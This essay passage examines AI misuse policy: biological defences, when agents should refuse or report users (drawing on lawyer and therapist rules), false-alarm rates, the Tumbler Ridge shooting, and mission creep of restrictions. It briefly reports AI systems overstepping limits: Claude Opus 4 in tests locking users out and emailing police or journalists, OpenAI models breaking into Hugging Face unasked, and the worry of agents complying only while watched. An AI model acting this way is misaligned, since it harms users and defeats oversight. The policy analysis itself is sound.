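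The email example fits crimes that happen often and do limited damage. Banks and email companies see thousands of frauds and can improve their filters after each one. With a contagious disease, the first failure could kill millions, so defenders may not have earlier, less harmful failures to learn from. They therefore have to build their defences against epidemics mostly in advance.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when a dangerous ability first appears in a model and when many people can get it cheaply. She thinks that stopping the ability's spread for good would require increasingly intrusive controls, and that society should use the delay to prepare.

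Open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted ones, and that lag may be too short for most of the preparations. The new American screening policy arrived 15 months after its deadline and will take 11 months to come fully into force. But governments have had more warning than the lag alone suggests, because AI companies have been talking about biological risk since 2023. Governments could have used those years to require screening or improve ventilation, since neither depends on exactly what the next model can do.

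In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without helping them attack others, including air filtration, faster vaccines and secure software. His reasons are partly political, as he suggests that freedom and decentralisation have survived more easily in places that are easy to defend, such as the Swiss mountains. People who can protect themselves need a powerful protector less, so better defences could address both catastrophic misuse and power concentration.

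Even Buterin does not rely on defence alone. In January 2025 he discussed giving governments the ability, as a last resort, to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. He was thinking mainly of superintelligent AI, but that ability would be an extreme form of central control.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei supports mandatory screening and signed the letter, but he calls screening a complement to safeguards on AI, "not a substitute". He also favours early detection, air purification, better protective equipment and rapid vaccines, but expects little from them for now, because a pathogen spreads by itself, whereas people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of others. Unless that response is extremely fast, much of the harm happens before it takes effect. In his July statement on open-weight models, he cited Operation Warp Speed,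 the American COVID vaccine programme, as an example of how slow defence can be.

Amodei is right about vaccines, but his argument is weaker for clean air, because filters that are already running work without anyone having to detect an outbreak or persuade people to come to a clinic. The difficulty is installing enough equipment beforehand, which depends more on money and building rules than on speed. Amodei allows that new technology could shift the balance towards defence.

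But too little of this equipment is in place yet to make safeguards on agents unnecessary. The experts who forecast that precautions would greatly reduce the risk assumed both screening and strict AI safeguards, so we can't tell from their estimate how much screening alone would achieve.

Better defences might also discourage people from trying. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes attribution, or working out who was behind an attack, among the deterrents. The threat of punishment would do little to stop someone who expects to die, but the prospect of failure might, because even a person who wants to kill everyone has little reason to spend a year on a virus that won't spread.

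### Who controls the checkpoint

DNA screening keeps control central but moves decisions about who may do what from AI companies to DNA suppliers and, under the American policy, to NIST, which will maintain the list of dangerous sequences. If suppliers wrongly refuse a scientist's order, the scientist may have to abandon an experiment. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives the government considerable leverage over universities. Years of order records could also reveal what a company is developing, although cryptography can hide orders from whoever screens them.

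Control over DNA sales is still much less power than control over everyone's agents. Most people never buy synthetic DNA, but they may use an agent to write to their doctor, manage their money or organise a protest. A DNA supplier learns who a customer is and what they ordered, while the provider of a hosted agent could learn what a person thinks about almost everything. An opposition politician whose DNA order is refused can still use an agent. Outsiders can also check a decision about DNA more easily than one about a conversation, because everyone examines the same sequence, while judging a conversation depends on what the person meant.

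Gronvall says screening guards only one of several routes to a dangerous pathogen, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics. Governments could extend screening to more equipment and materials, but each addition would give officials more say over ordinary science.

Biological defences differ in how much power they give anyone. Clean air and a respirator at home protect people without anybody's permission. Pooled wastewater samples don't identify individuals, though samples from a single building could reveal more. Vaccines depend on a few manufacturers and on the agencies that approve and distribute them. Health agencies gain most power when the other defences fail, as in spring 2020, when governments told several billion people to stay at home. Someone who fears concentrated power therefore has a strong reason to want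 filters and respirators in place before the next epidemic, deliberate or not.

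## When a loyal agent should refuse or report its user

Some people will tell their agents that they want to kill, however good other defences become. Lawyers and therapists have long dealt with this problem. They owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality, but they may not help with a murder, and sometimes they may or must warn somebody about one. Their rules are a natural starting point for an agent that is supposed to be loyal to its user.

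### What a lawyer keeps secret

In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally prevents a court from making a lawyer reveal what a client said in confidence to get legal advice. It protects a man who tells his lawyer about a murder he committed last year. It doesn't protect him if he asks how to hide the body of someone he plans to kill next week, because of the crime-fraud exception. The exception works roughly like this:

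1. The client seeks advice that would help with a crime or fraud he is committing or planning. The client's purpose is what counts, so the exception can apply even if the lawyer suspected nothing.
2. Someone who wants the evidence, usually a prosecutor, asks a judge to set the privilege aside. An accusation isn't enough. In *Clark v. United States* (1933), the Supreme Court required some evidence that the charge had a foundation in fact.
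3. The judge may want to examine the disputed communications privately before deciding. *United States v. Zolin* (1989) concerned recordings that tax investigators wanted and the Church of Scientology called privileged. The Court held that a judge may listen only after seeing facts that would give a reasonable person a good-faith belief that the recordings may reveal evidence of the exception.
4. The judge decides. Only communications that furthered the crime lose their protection.

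The exception determines what evidence a court can have, usually after a crime has come to light, so it rarely prevents an attack. It doesn't require a lawyer to report anyone. The profession's ethics rules deal with prevention. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adapted, a lawyer may not knowingly help a client commit a crime. Rule 1.6(b) also permits lawyers to reveal what they reasonably believe is necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". Some states, including Florida and Illinois, make this a duty. The harm need not be imminent. The official commentary's example is a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply, which may make people ill only much later.

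### The therapist's duty to protect

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have found out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

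In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The court also noted that Poddar, the patient who killed Tarasoff, had broken off treatment after the police questioned him. The only report anyone made failed to protect Tarasoff, and it may have ended treatment that could have changed his mind.

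Many states now require therapists to act, while others only permit it, and the conditions vary. California limits the duty to reasonably identifiable victims, and a therapist can fulfil it by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. In 2016, Washington's Supreme Court extended the duty to foreseeable victims the patient had never named. In 1999, the Texas Supreme Court declined to create any duty to warn, though Texas therapists may contact the police or medical staff.

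There is little good evidence on whether such duties save lives. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared homicide rates across American states and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised them by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. But 5% of American homicides is hundreds of deaths a year, which seems a lot for a rule that matters only when a future killer is in therapy. Some other difference between the states may explain part of the result. In a small 1996 study, the psychiatrists Renée Binder and Dale McNiel asked trainee psychiatrists about warnings they had given. Most thought the warning had done little harm to the treatment or had even helped it, but they could not report on patients who had stayed away from therapy.

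The evidence on AI users is even more indirect. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared forced treatment. It also cites a fall in visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. If agents had a billion users and a reporting rule made one in a thousand hold back, a million people would tell their agents less. They would probably include some whom a conversation might have steered away from violence.

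### Four things an agent could do

"Reporting" and "refusing" are often discussed together, but an agent could do four separate things when its user asks for help with a killing:

| The agent's action | Closest professional rule | Who learns of the request | Cost of a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | A lawyer may not help with a crime | Nobody new | The user loses some help |
| Warn the user | A lawyer explains the limits of what they can do | Nobody new | Annoyance or embarrassment |
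| Tell the provider | None that is close | The provider's staff | Strangers read private conversations, and the user may lose the account |
| Tell the authorities | Rule 1.6(b) and *Tarasoff* | The police, and perhaps a court | Investigation or arrest |

Refusing a request or warning the user doesn't require anyone to monitor the conversation, and it gives nobody new power over the user except whoever decided what the agent should refuse. A warning can also give an innocent person the chance to explain, but it may lead a real plotter to be more careful or switch to an open-weight model. Telling the provider or the police requires someone outside the conversation to receive the information and act on it.

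Refusal is arguably the response most compatible with loyalty. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents in high-stakes settings should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to break core parts of criminal and constitutional law, whoever gave the order. Their proposal would place legal duties directly on agents without giving them the rights of a legal person. Older proposals for law-abiding machines assumed that programmers had to translate each law into code, but current models can read a statute and reason about it.

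Agents that refuse unlawful orders would restrain the powerful as well as the lone killer. Human soldiers and clerks can refuse such orders, and a government that replaces them with obedient agents loses that check. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that governments should verify that agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to" before entrusting them with state power. Requiring agents to report users to the authorities doesn't provide this protection when the authorities are breaking the law.

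Law-following has two weaknesses. First, the law may be unjust. An agent that followed every law would refuse to help organise a protest in a country that bans them, so the restriction to core criminal and constitutional law is important. Second, an agent may not follow the law reliably. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that an agent could appear to comply during tests and stop complying once oversight weakens. That worry is reasonable, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone asking them to.

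An agent with an email account could also contact the police on its own. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked the user out or emailed journalists and law enforcement in tests where it had access to a computer, instructions to take bold initiative, and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user. This seems the worst way to make a report, because nobody would check the evidence before the message went out. The agent may have misunderstood what it saw, or the evidence may be part of a novel in progress or a forgery planted to get the user into trouble.

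### Where the comparison with professionals breaks down

A therapist usually knows the patient's history, can ask questions over several weeks and can lose their licence. An agent may have only a few paragraphs of text and no idea who wrote them. The gap in knowledge is narrowing, since an agent that manages someone's email and shopping may know more about them than a therapist who sees them for an hour a week. But an agent can't lose a licence or be sued, so responsibility falls on the provider.

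Professionals also decide case by case. If one therapist is too quick to call the police, a few dozen patients suffer, and they can find another therapist. An AI provider applies one policy to everybody, so a bad rule harms many people at once, and a government that wants more reports needs to persuade only a few companies. The advantage of a single policy is that outsiders can test and debate it, which they can't do with the private judgement of thousands of therapists.

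The order of events also differs. In *Zolin*, the Supreme Court required some evidence before even a judge could listen to the recordings, whereas a provider that scans conversations for signs of violence examines everyone's to find the evidence. Software does most of this, which is less intrusive than a stranger reading the conversations, but the crime-fraud exception is still a poor precedent for the practice. *Tarasoff* is a better one, since a therapist also hears the threat before anyone else suspects it, although the patient chose to talk to the therapist.

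Users also have less secrecy to begin with. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that privilege didn't cover documents a fraud defendant had made with Claude and later given to his lawyers. His reasons were that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass users' data to others, including the authorities. He left open whether privilege would apply if a lawyer had told the client to use the model. But the same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT, because the rule that protects materials people prepare for a lawsuit covered them.

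These early rulings don't settle the law, but for now a person who discusses a divorce or a criminal charge with an agent can be much less sure of secrecy than a lawyer's client. American law limits what email and messaging providers may volunteer to the government. They can disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, and otherwise the police mainly need a warrant. Whether that law applies to AI companies is unsettled. Anyone who argues that agents should report their users because professionals report some clients should also accept strong confidentiality for everyone else, since professionals provide that too.

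### A hundred thousand false alarms

The size of a provider's user base creates a problem that no therapist has. In the earlier illustration, with 1,000 plotters among a billion users, a classifier flagged about a million harmless people. Suppose a better detector still catches 99% of the plotters but wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000. It will flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about 1% of its flags are right. Results for other rates are:

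| Innocent users flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 50% |

In general, if a share *p* of users are plotters, the detector catches a share *d* of them and it flags a share *f* of everyone else, the share of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

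When *p* is one in a million, *f* has to be about as small before even half the flags are right.

Human reviewers can help a great deal. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 101,000 flags would take about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for some 14 people. If the reviewers passed on 90% of the real plotters and 1% of the innocent people, the police would hear about 891 plotters and 1,000 innocent people, so nearly half the reports would be right. Many people would accept that error rate to prevent mass murder, if the police began with a careful conversation rather than an armed raid.

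But 1% may be optimistic, because the innocent people who trigger a good detector are the ones who look most like plotters. They include novelists, virologists and angry people who would never hurt anyone. If reviewers reported 10% of these people to the police instead, 10,000 reports would be mistaken and only 8% of all reports would be correct.

The same detector's flags would be right much more often for more common crimes. If 100,000 of the billion users were planning a shooting, about half of the flags would be right even before a person reviewed them. Judged by the share of reports that are mistaken, then, reporting is easier to justify for ordinary violence than for the very rare attacks that could kill millions. But a correct report of a plot to start a pandemic would prevent far more deaths, which is a reason both to accept more mistakes there and to make sure that someone competent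 examines each flag.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then shot six people dead at a local school before killing herself. The case has done more than any other to shape the rules on when AI providers report users to the police, although it was not catastrophic misuse in the sense of mass death through AI.

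OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then considered whether to tell the police. The reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated the question. British Columbia alleges that staff recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders rejected the advice (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

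The detector and the first stage of human review had therefore both worked. As Cheon and colleagues point out, the dispute is about where OpenAI set the threshold for a referral. The ban achieved little because Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under its newer rules. That doesn't show that a report would have prevented the shooting, since the police would have had to take it seriously and find grounds to act months before the attack. In Poddar's case, the police questioned the right man and let him go. But a report would have given them a chance to intervene, which the ban did not.

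ChatGPT may also have failed to refuse. British Columbia's attorney general said she was shocked by an article alleging that ChatGPT had vividly described to the attacker how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, according to paNOW's *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). If the allegation is true, debate about involving the police has drawn attention away from a simpler failure, since ChatGPT could have refused without judging whether the attacker was serious.

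### Policies, lawsuits and a Canadian bill

OpenAI says it had begun loosening its criteria before the shooting. Under the newer rules, it can refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a date, if reviewers still see a risk of imminent violence. It also promised Canada a direct contact for its police and better detection of banned users who return. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to go further and reconsider whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to the federal police. The request applied only to OpenAI and to past conversations, and no court was involved.

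In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, and the company published its procedure. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that OpenAI uses automated detection and review by trained staff, investigates the most serious cases more deeply, and calls the police when there is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and users can appeal against a ban.

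Other companies have published less. Cheon and colleagues read 27 documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and found that only OpenAI said that people decide whether to make a referral. None of the six said which facts would lead to a referral or promised to tell users afterwards that it had reported them. OpenAI's privacy policy still allows it to share data with governments for broader purposes, such as protecting its property, so its narrow promise holds only if the safety notice takes precedence over that policy. Company practice may be better or worse than these documents suggest.

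In September 2026 a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, its staff reviewed them and the company told the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. She said she had used Claude as a diary. Anthropic could hardly have ignored the messages, since they named a target and a weapon. It is much less clear whether they were a crime, because some laws on threats assume that the threat was sent to another person or visible to one. Cheon and colleagues propose requiring a judge's approval before prosecutors can use a referred conversation to punish someone for the conversation itself. The police could still use it to prevent an attack.

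Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting and victims' families have sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims, and British Columbia added its own claim in September. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI wants the victims' cases heard in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The company argues that the cases raise questions about local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation.

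If the plaintiffs win, AI companies could have something like a *Tarasoff* duty without a therapist's duty of confidentiality. Even the threat of losing may change what companies do. Failing to report a user who goes on to kill can lead to dozens of lawsuits and a public apology, while an innocent person who gets a visit from the police will usually have a weak claim or none. A company that wants to limit its costs will therefore tend to report too many people, unless the law also penalises careless reports.

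Canadians have disagreed about what the law should require. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold for reporting. The law professor Michael Geist argued instead that companies should be open about their practices (*More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, 2026). The federal government's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, seems closer to Geist's position. Operators would have to describe any procedures they have for alerting the police to serious risks and publish how often they do so, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. They would also need emergency measures for crises (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). The bill was still before a parliamentary committee in early December 2026 (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

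Publishing the number of reports is useful, but it doesn't show how many were mistaken. A provider that reports 500 people a year could be right about 400 of them or only five. Finding out would require the police to say what they found, and someone other than the provider to compare those findings with the original conversations.

### Plots with no date and no named victim

All these rules were written with ordinary violence in mind, and they fit a biological attack badly. Someone making a pathogen may work for months, so the danger isn't imminent until it is nearly too late. They may also not be targeting anyone in particular. Under a rule like California's, which depends on an identifiable victim, a therapist might have a clear duty to protect a patient's ex-girlfriend but no clear duty to act when the patient threatens everyone. The lawyers' rule fits better because it requires only that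 death or serious injury be reasonably certain. The example of the poisoned water supply, for instance, includes no date or named victim.

Cheon and colleagues suggest a narrow exception that could close this gap. They would normally require an imminent threat and an identifiable target before a provider reports a user. Under the exception, a provider could also report someone whose conversations reveal concrete preparations, if a human reviewer confirms that the person intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. A man who writes that he wants to kill as many people as possible and has bought equipment to grow a virus would meet that test. The provider would have to publish the exception in advance.

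Without a stated intention, though, such preparations look like ordinary research, and reporting everyone who asks about growing cells would send the police to thousands of laboratories. A user who never mentions killing anyone will usually not be reported, though the agent could still refuse to help with the most dangerous steps. Most lone attackers do share their ideas with somebody, so reporting could still catch many of the careless ones, but it is least likely to catch a disciplined scientist who knows what the provider is looking for.

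## How misuse restrictions spread to other purposes

A procedure for reporting people who plan mass murder could later be used to report people who plan a labor strike. This spread of a restriction from its original purpose to others, called mission creep, matters a great deal to the objection to giving everyone capable agents. If narrow bans tend to grow, they could lead to the kind of control over everyone's agents that many of the bans' supporters wanted to avoid.

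### Why the second use is cheaper

Much of the cost of a restriction comes from building the system that enforces it. Before a blocking system exists, blocking a new category of content is worthwhile only if the benefit to whoever wants it blocked exceeds the cost of building the system plus the cost of adding the category. Once the system exists, the benefit only has to exceed the cost of adding the category. A film studio that would gain £1 million from blocking a pirate site would not pay £10 million to build a blocking system, but it would pay £50,000 to add the site to one that somebody else had already built.

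*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope. His example in *Slippery Slope June* is gun registration. Registration doesn't take anyone's gun away, but a government that later wanted to confiscate guns would know where to find them. Volokh's costs include learning how to run such a project, and people who have run one are less likely to bungle the next.

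Restrictions can also widen for reasons other than cost. Lists of banned items tend to grow because officials may be blamed if something goes wrong after they remove an entry, but are rarely blamed for adding one. The threshold for blocking can also fall, since a provider that refuses to help with killing thousands will find it awkward to explain why it allows help with killing one. The operator may use the same controls to serve its own business interests. Officials may also ask a company to do more, as Canada's AI minister did when he asked OpenAI to reconsider a year of flagged messages. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them, but a company that depends on government goodwill may comply without being coerced.

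The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops argues in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that changes like these seem gradual but transform what a system is for, so people should debate them as they would a new system.

### From child abuse images to pirated films

In 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, launched a system called Cleanfeed to block websites that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, identified as carrying child abuse images. Seven years later, six film studios asked the High Court to make BT take the same measures against Newzbin2, a members-only site that collected links to pirated films (Loeb & Loeb, 2011). The judge agreed on 28 July 2011. According to Out-Law's *High Court forces BT to block links to pirate site*, no British court had made such an order under copyright law before.

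The final order, in October, gave BT 14 days to comply. SCL's *Newzbin Block* reproduces its wording, which covers customers "to whose internet service the system known as Cleanfeed is applied". The new restriction therefore applied to whichever customers the old system covered.

Tony Prosser, a legal scholar at Bristol, expected other claims to follow, and they did. In 2014 the same judge ordered internet providers to block sites that sold counterfeit luxury goods. But in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the brand owners had to pay the providers' costs of complying. That is a useful check, because people who want a new restriction have more reason to hold back if they have to pay for it themselves.

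This is a clear case of mission creep, but the studios had to argue for it in open court, under a copyright law that Parliament had already passed, and the judge could have refused. An AI provider can add a subject to its own classifier without persuading a judge.

### Searches for terrorists and drug dealers

American police normally have to tell people that they have searched their homes. Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, lets a judge delay that notice, so that officers can enter secretly, look around and leave. The Department of Justice told Congress it needed the power to avoid "tipping off terrorists", according to the digital rights group EFF. Police made 47 of these searches between September 2001 and April 2003. EFF gives these figures for later years, which seem to include requests to extend a delay:

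| Year to September | Requests | For terrorism | For drugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 3,970 | 37 (0.9%) | 3,034 (76%) |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 31 (0.5%) | 5,093 (75%) |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 51 (0.5%) | 9,401 (84%) |

Courts issued nearly 20,000 new delayed-notice search warrants in fiscal 2020, and police used them in fewer than 250 terrorism investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021). U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* records 16,987 requests for new warrants in fiscal 2023. Drug cases made up 72% of these requests, and judges denied 73 (less than half a percent).

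The law never limited this power to terrorism, though people often cite these numbers as mission creep. Congress heard an argument about terrorists, but the Congressional Research Service explains that Section 213 covers evidence of any federal crime. It adds that police had made such searches before 2001, and the three earlier appeals court cases it describes concerned methamphetamine or child pornography. The wording of a power is therefore a better guide to its future use than the speeches in favour of it. A law that let officials restrict agents to prevent "serious threats to public safety" would also cover much more than catastrophic misuse, even if its sponsors justified it by the threat of smallpox.

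### Apple's scanner

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to its online storage. The phone would turn each photo into a short code and compare it with a list of codes for the known images.

Apple (2021) designed the system assuming that somebody might try to slip other images onto the list. The list would include only images submitted by child safety organisations under at least two governments. Apple could not see any matches until an account had about 30, and then a person would check them. Every phone would carry the same list, and outsiders could verify that nobody had secretly altered it. 9to5Mac (2021) reported that Apple also promised to refuse any government request to add other kinds of image.

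Fourteen computer security experts argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) that only policy would prevent a scanner for abuse images from being used to search for anything a government disliked, and that a software update could extend it from pictures to text. They cited Green Dam, a program that China ordered computer makers to supply in 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned religious movement, and reported matches to the authorities.

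In *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), two technical directors in British intelligence agreed that scanning on people's devices needed public debate, but thought the risk to privacy was probably manageable in most cases and depended heavily on the service.

Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. In a letter to a campaign group the following August, Apple (2023) wrote that scanning for one type of content could create a desire to search for others, and asked how users could be sure that nobody had turned the tool on political or religious activity. Two years earlier, it had answered that question confidently. Apple never switched the scanner on, and it sells phones partly on their privacy, so its change of mind doesn't prove that the scanner would have spread to other uses. But the experts were right that a promise to refuse is weak protection, because a company can't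 easily ignore a valid law in a country where it does business.

An AI provider could redirect a classifier more easily than Apple could have redirected its scanner. A classifier can cover a new subject once somebody gives it new rules and examples, whereas the scanner's fingerprints match only pictures that somebody has already found and listed.

### Restrictions that stayed narrow

Many colour photocopiers and some image editors, including Photoshop, block the copying of banknotes. Publishers would presumably have liked copiers to block books as well, but the restriction has covered only money for more than twenty years. One reason is that the machines detect special marks in the design of the notes, so extending the block to books would have meant changing the books. Customers would also have avoided a copier that couldn't copy books.

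Anti-counterfeiting tools that record information are less reassuring. Many colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots to each page that encode the printer's serial number, and these dots can help identify a whistleblower as easily as a forger.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, includes lists of chemicals under special control. Its member states first changed those lists in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents after an attack in Salisbury, England. The lists have probably stayed short because states with opposing interests have to agree on additions, and many have chemical industries that would bear the cost.

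Nobody seems to have counted what share of narrow restrictions spread, and the ones that did are better known. Still, Cleanfeed fits Volokh's argument. A system that can block anything tends to gain new uses if adding one is easy and someone with influence wants it. A detector that recognises only one thing, or a list that is hard to change, can stay narrow for decades.

### What AI providers restrict

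Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have both widened restrictions and relaxed them:

| Date | Change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses | Narrower |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from the dangers it tracks as potentially catastrophic | Narrower |
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds classifiers against weapons of mass destruction to Claude Opus 4 | Wider |
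| June 2026 | Anthropic restricts Fable 5 on hacking, most biology and chemistry, distillation and building advanced AI | Much wider |
| August 2026 | Anthropic relaxes the biology rules | Narrower |
| September 2026 | Anthropic lets its public model look for software flaws | Narrower |

The restrictions expanded most in biology, but their purpose was still to catch weapons research. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons and was no longer certain that this was enough. The underlying model could, for example, predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which is useful for gene therapy and perhaps for making a dangerous virus. The unchanged purpose may not matter to a biologist whose question is blocked, but a block that exists only to catch weapons research can shrink as the classifier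 improves, and this one shrank within two months.

The hacking rules cover much smaller harms than the catastrophes people usually cite to justify them. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should stop. The list includes sabotaging power and water systems, but also defacing websites and making stalkerware, which lets someone secretly monitor another person's phone. Few people will object to those last two bans, but they extend a safeguard against disaster to ordinary crime. Anthropic says it may add or remove items.

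These classifiers don't cover ordinary fraud, cheating in games or automated copying of websites, though other safeguards cover some of them. One rule should also narrow over time. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and fewer flaws will meet that test as those models improve. A rule that depends on uplift gives the provider a reason to lift a restriction once it no longer achieves anything.

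### Safeguards that protect the provider

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5's classifiers also covered distillation. Anthropic argued that a rival could copy the model's abilities this way and release them without its safeguards. This is plausible, because people could use such a copy to escape every restriction on the original. But a company that cared only about revenue would want the same rule, so the rule isn't evidence of which motive mattered more.

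The limit on helping users build advanced AI is a clearer example of safeguards serving a commercial purpose. Willison (2026) quotes the safety report that Anthropic released with Fable 5, according to which the model would give less effective help with tasks such as designing AI chips or systems for training large models. Anthropic would do this by changing the user's prompt or the model's internal workings, and expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It worried that recent models could speed up their own development. But it also said that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service, and that it was enforcing this restriction through its safeguards.

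Anthropic could still use the full model for its own research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that this would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". After the outcry, Anthropic ended the secrecy within about a day but kept the restriction. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that restricted requests now openly lead to a refusal or a weaker model. It compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write software that competes with its own.

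In the past three years, a provider has used its safety systems to enforce a commercial rule. No provider in a democracy is publicly known to have used its weapons safeguards against political activity, but three years is a short record and this remains possible.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks makes the broader accusation that Anthropic is running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* Regulatory capture means companies bend public rules to their own advantage. On this view, Anthropic frightens governments into passing rules that it can afford to follow and its competitors can't.

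Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the largest AI companies and help smaller ones, pointing to exemptions for companies with low revenue or small training budgets (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing. Sacks answered that a regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval and make the United States fall behind China. Kahn thinks regulation and competition conflict less than this debate suggests. For example, large restaurant chains probably find safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants.

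Amodei has the stronger argument on legislation so far. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which includes Anthropic but not start-ups. Such exemptions are less help to a large company that releases open weights, and they could disappear if Congress wrote a stricter law. Sacks's charge fits Anthropic's own restrictions better than the laws it supports, because Anthropic doesn't exempt small companies from its restrictions on using Claude to build rival models.

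### When the state writes the list

China's rules for public AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. A 2024 technical standard set out tests for these requirements. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Providers also need a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords.

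An American provider tests a biology classifier in much the same way, by measuring how many dangerous questions it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. So the same methods can enforce political doctrine. But China's rules included political control from the beginning, so this isn't a case of mission creep. China's example is a reason to worry about who could take over a provider's safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence that bans on helping with weapons lead to censorship.

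Democratic governments may also be tempted to extend misuse restrictions to other purposes. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order doesn't cover citizens' agents, but a company might adjust its model for everyone if that is cheaper than maintaining two versions.

### Keeping a restriction narrow

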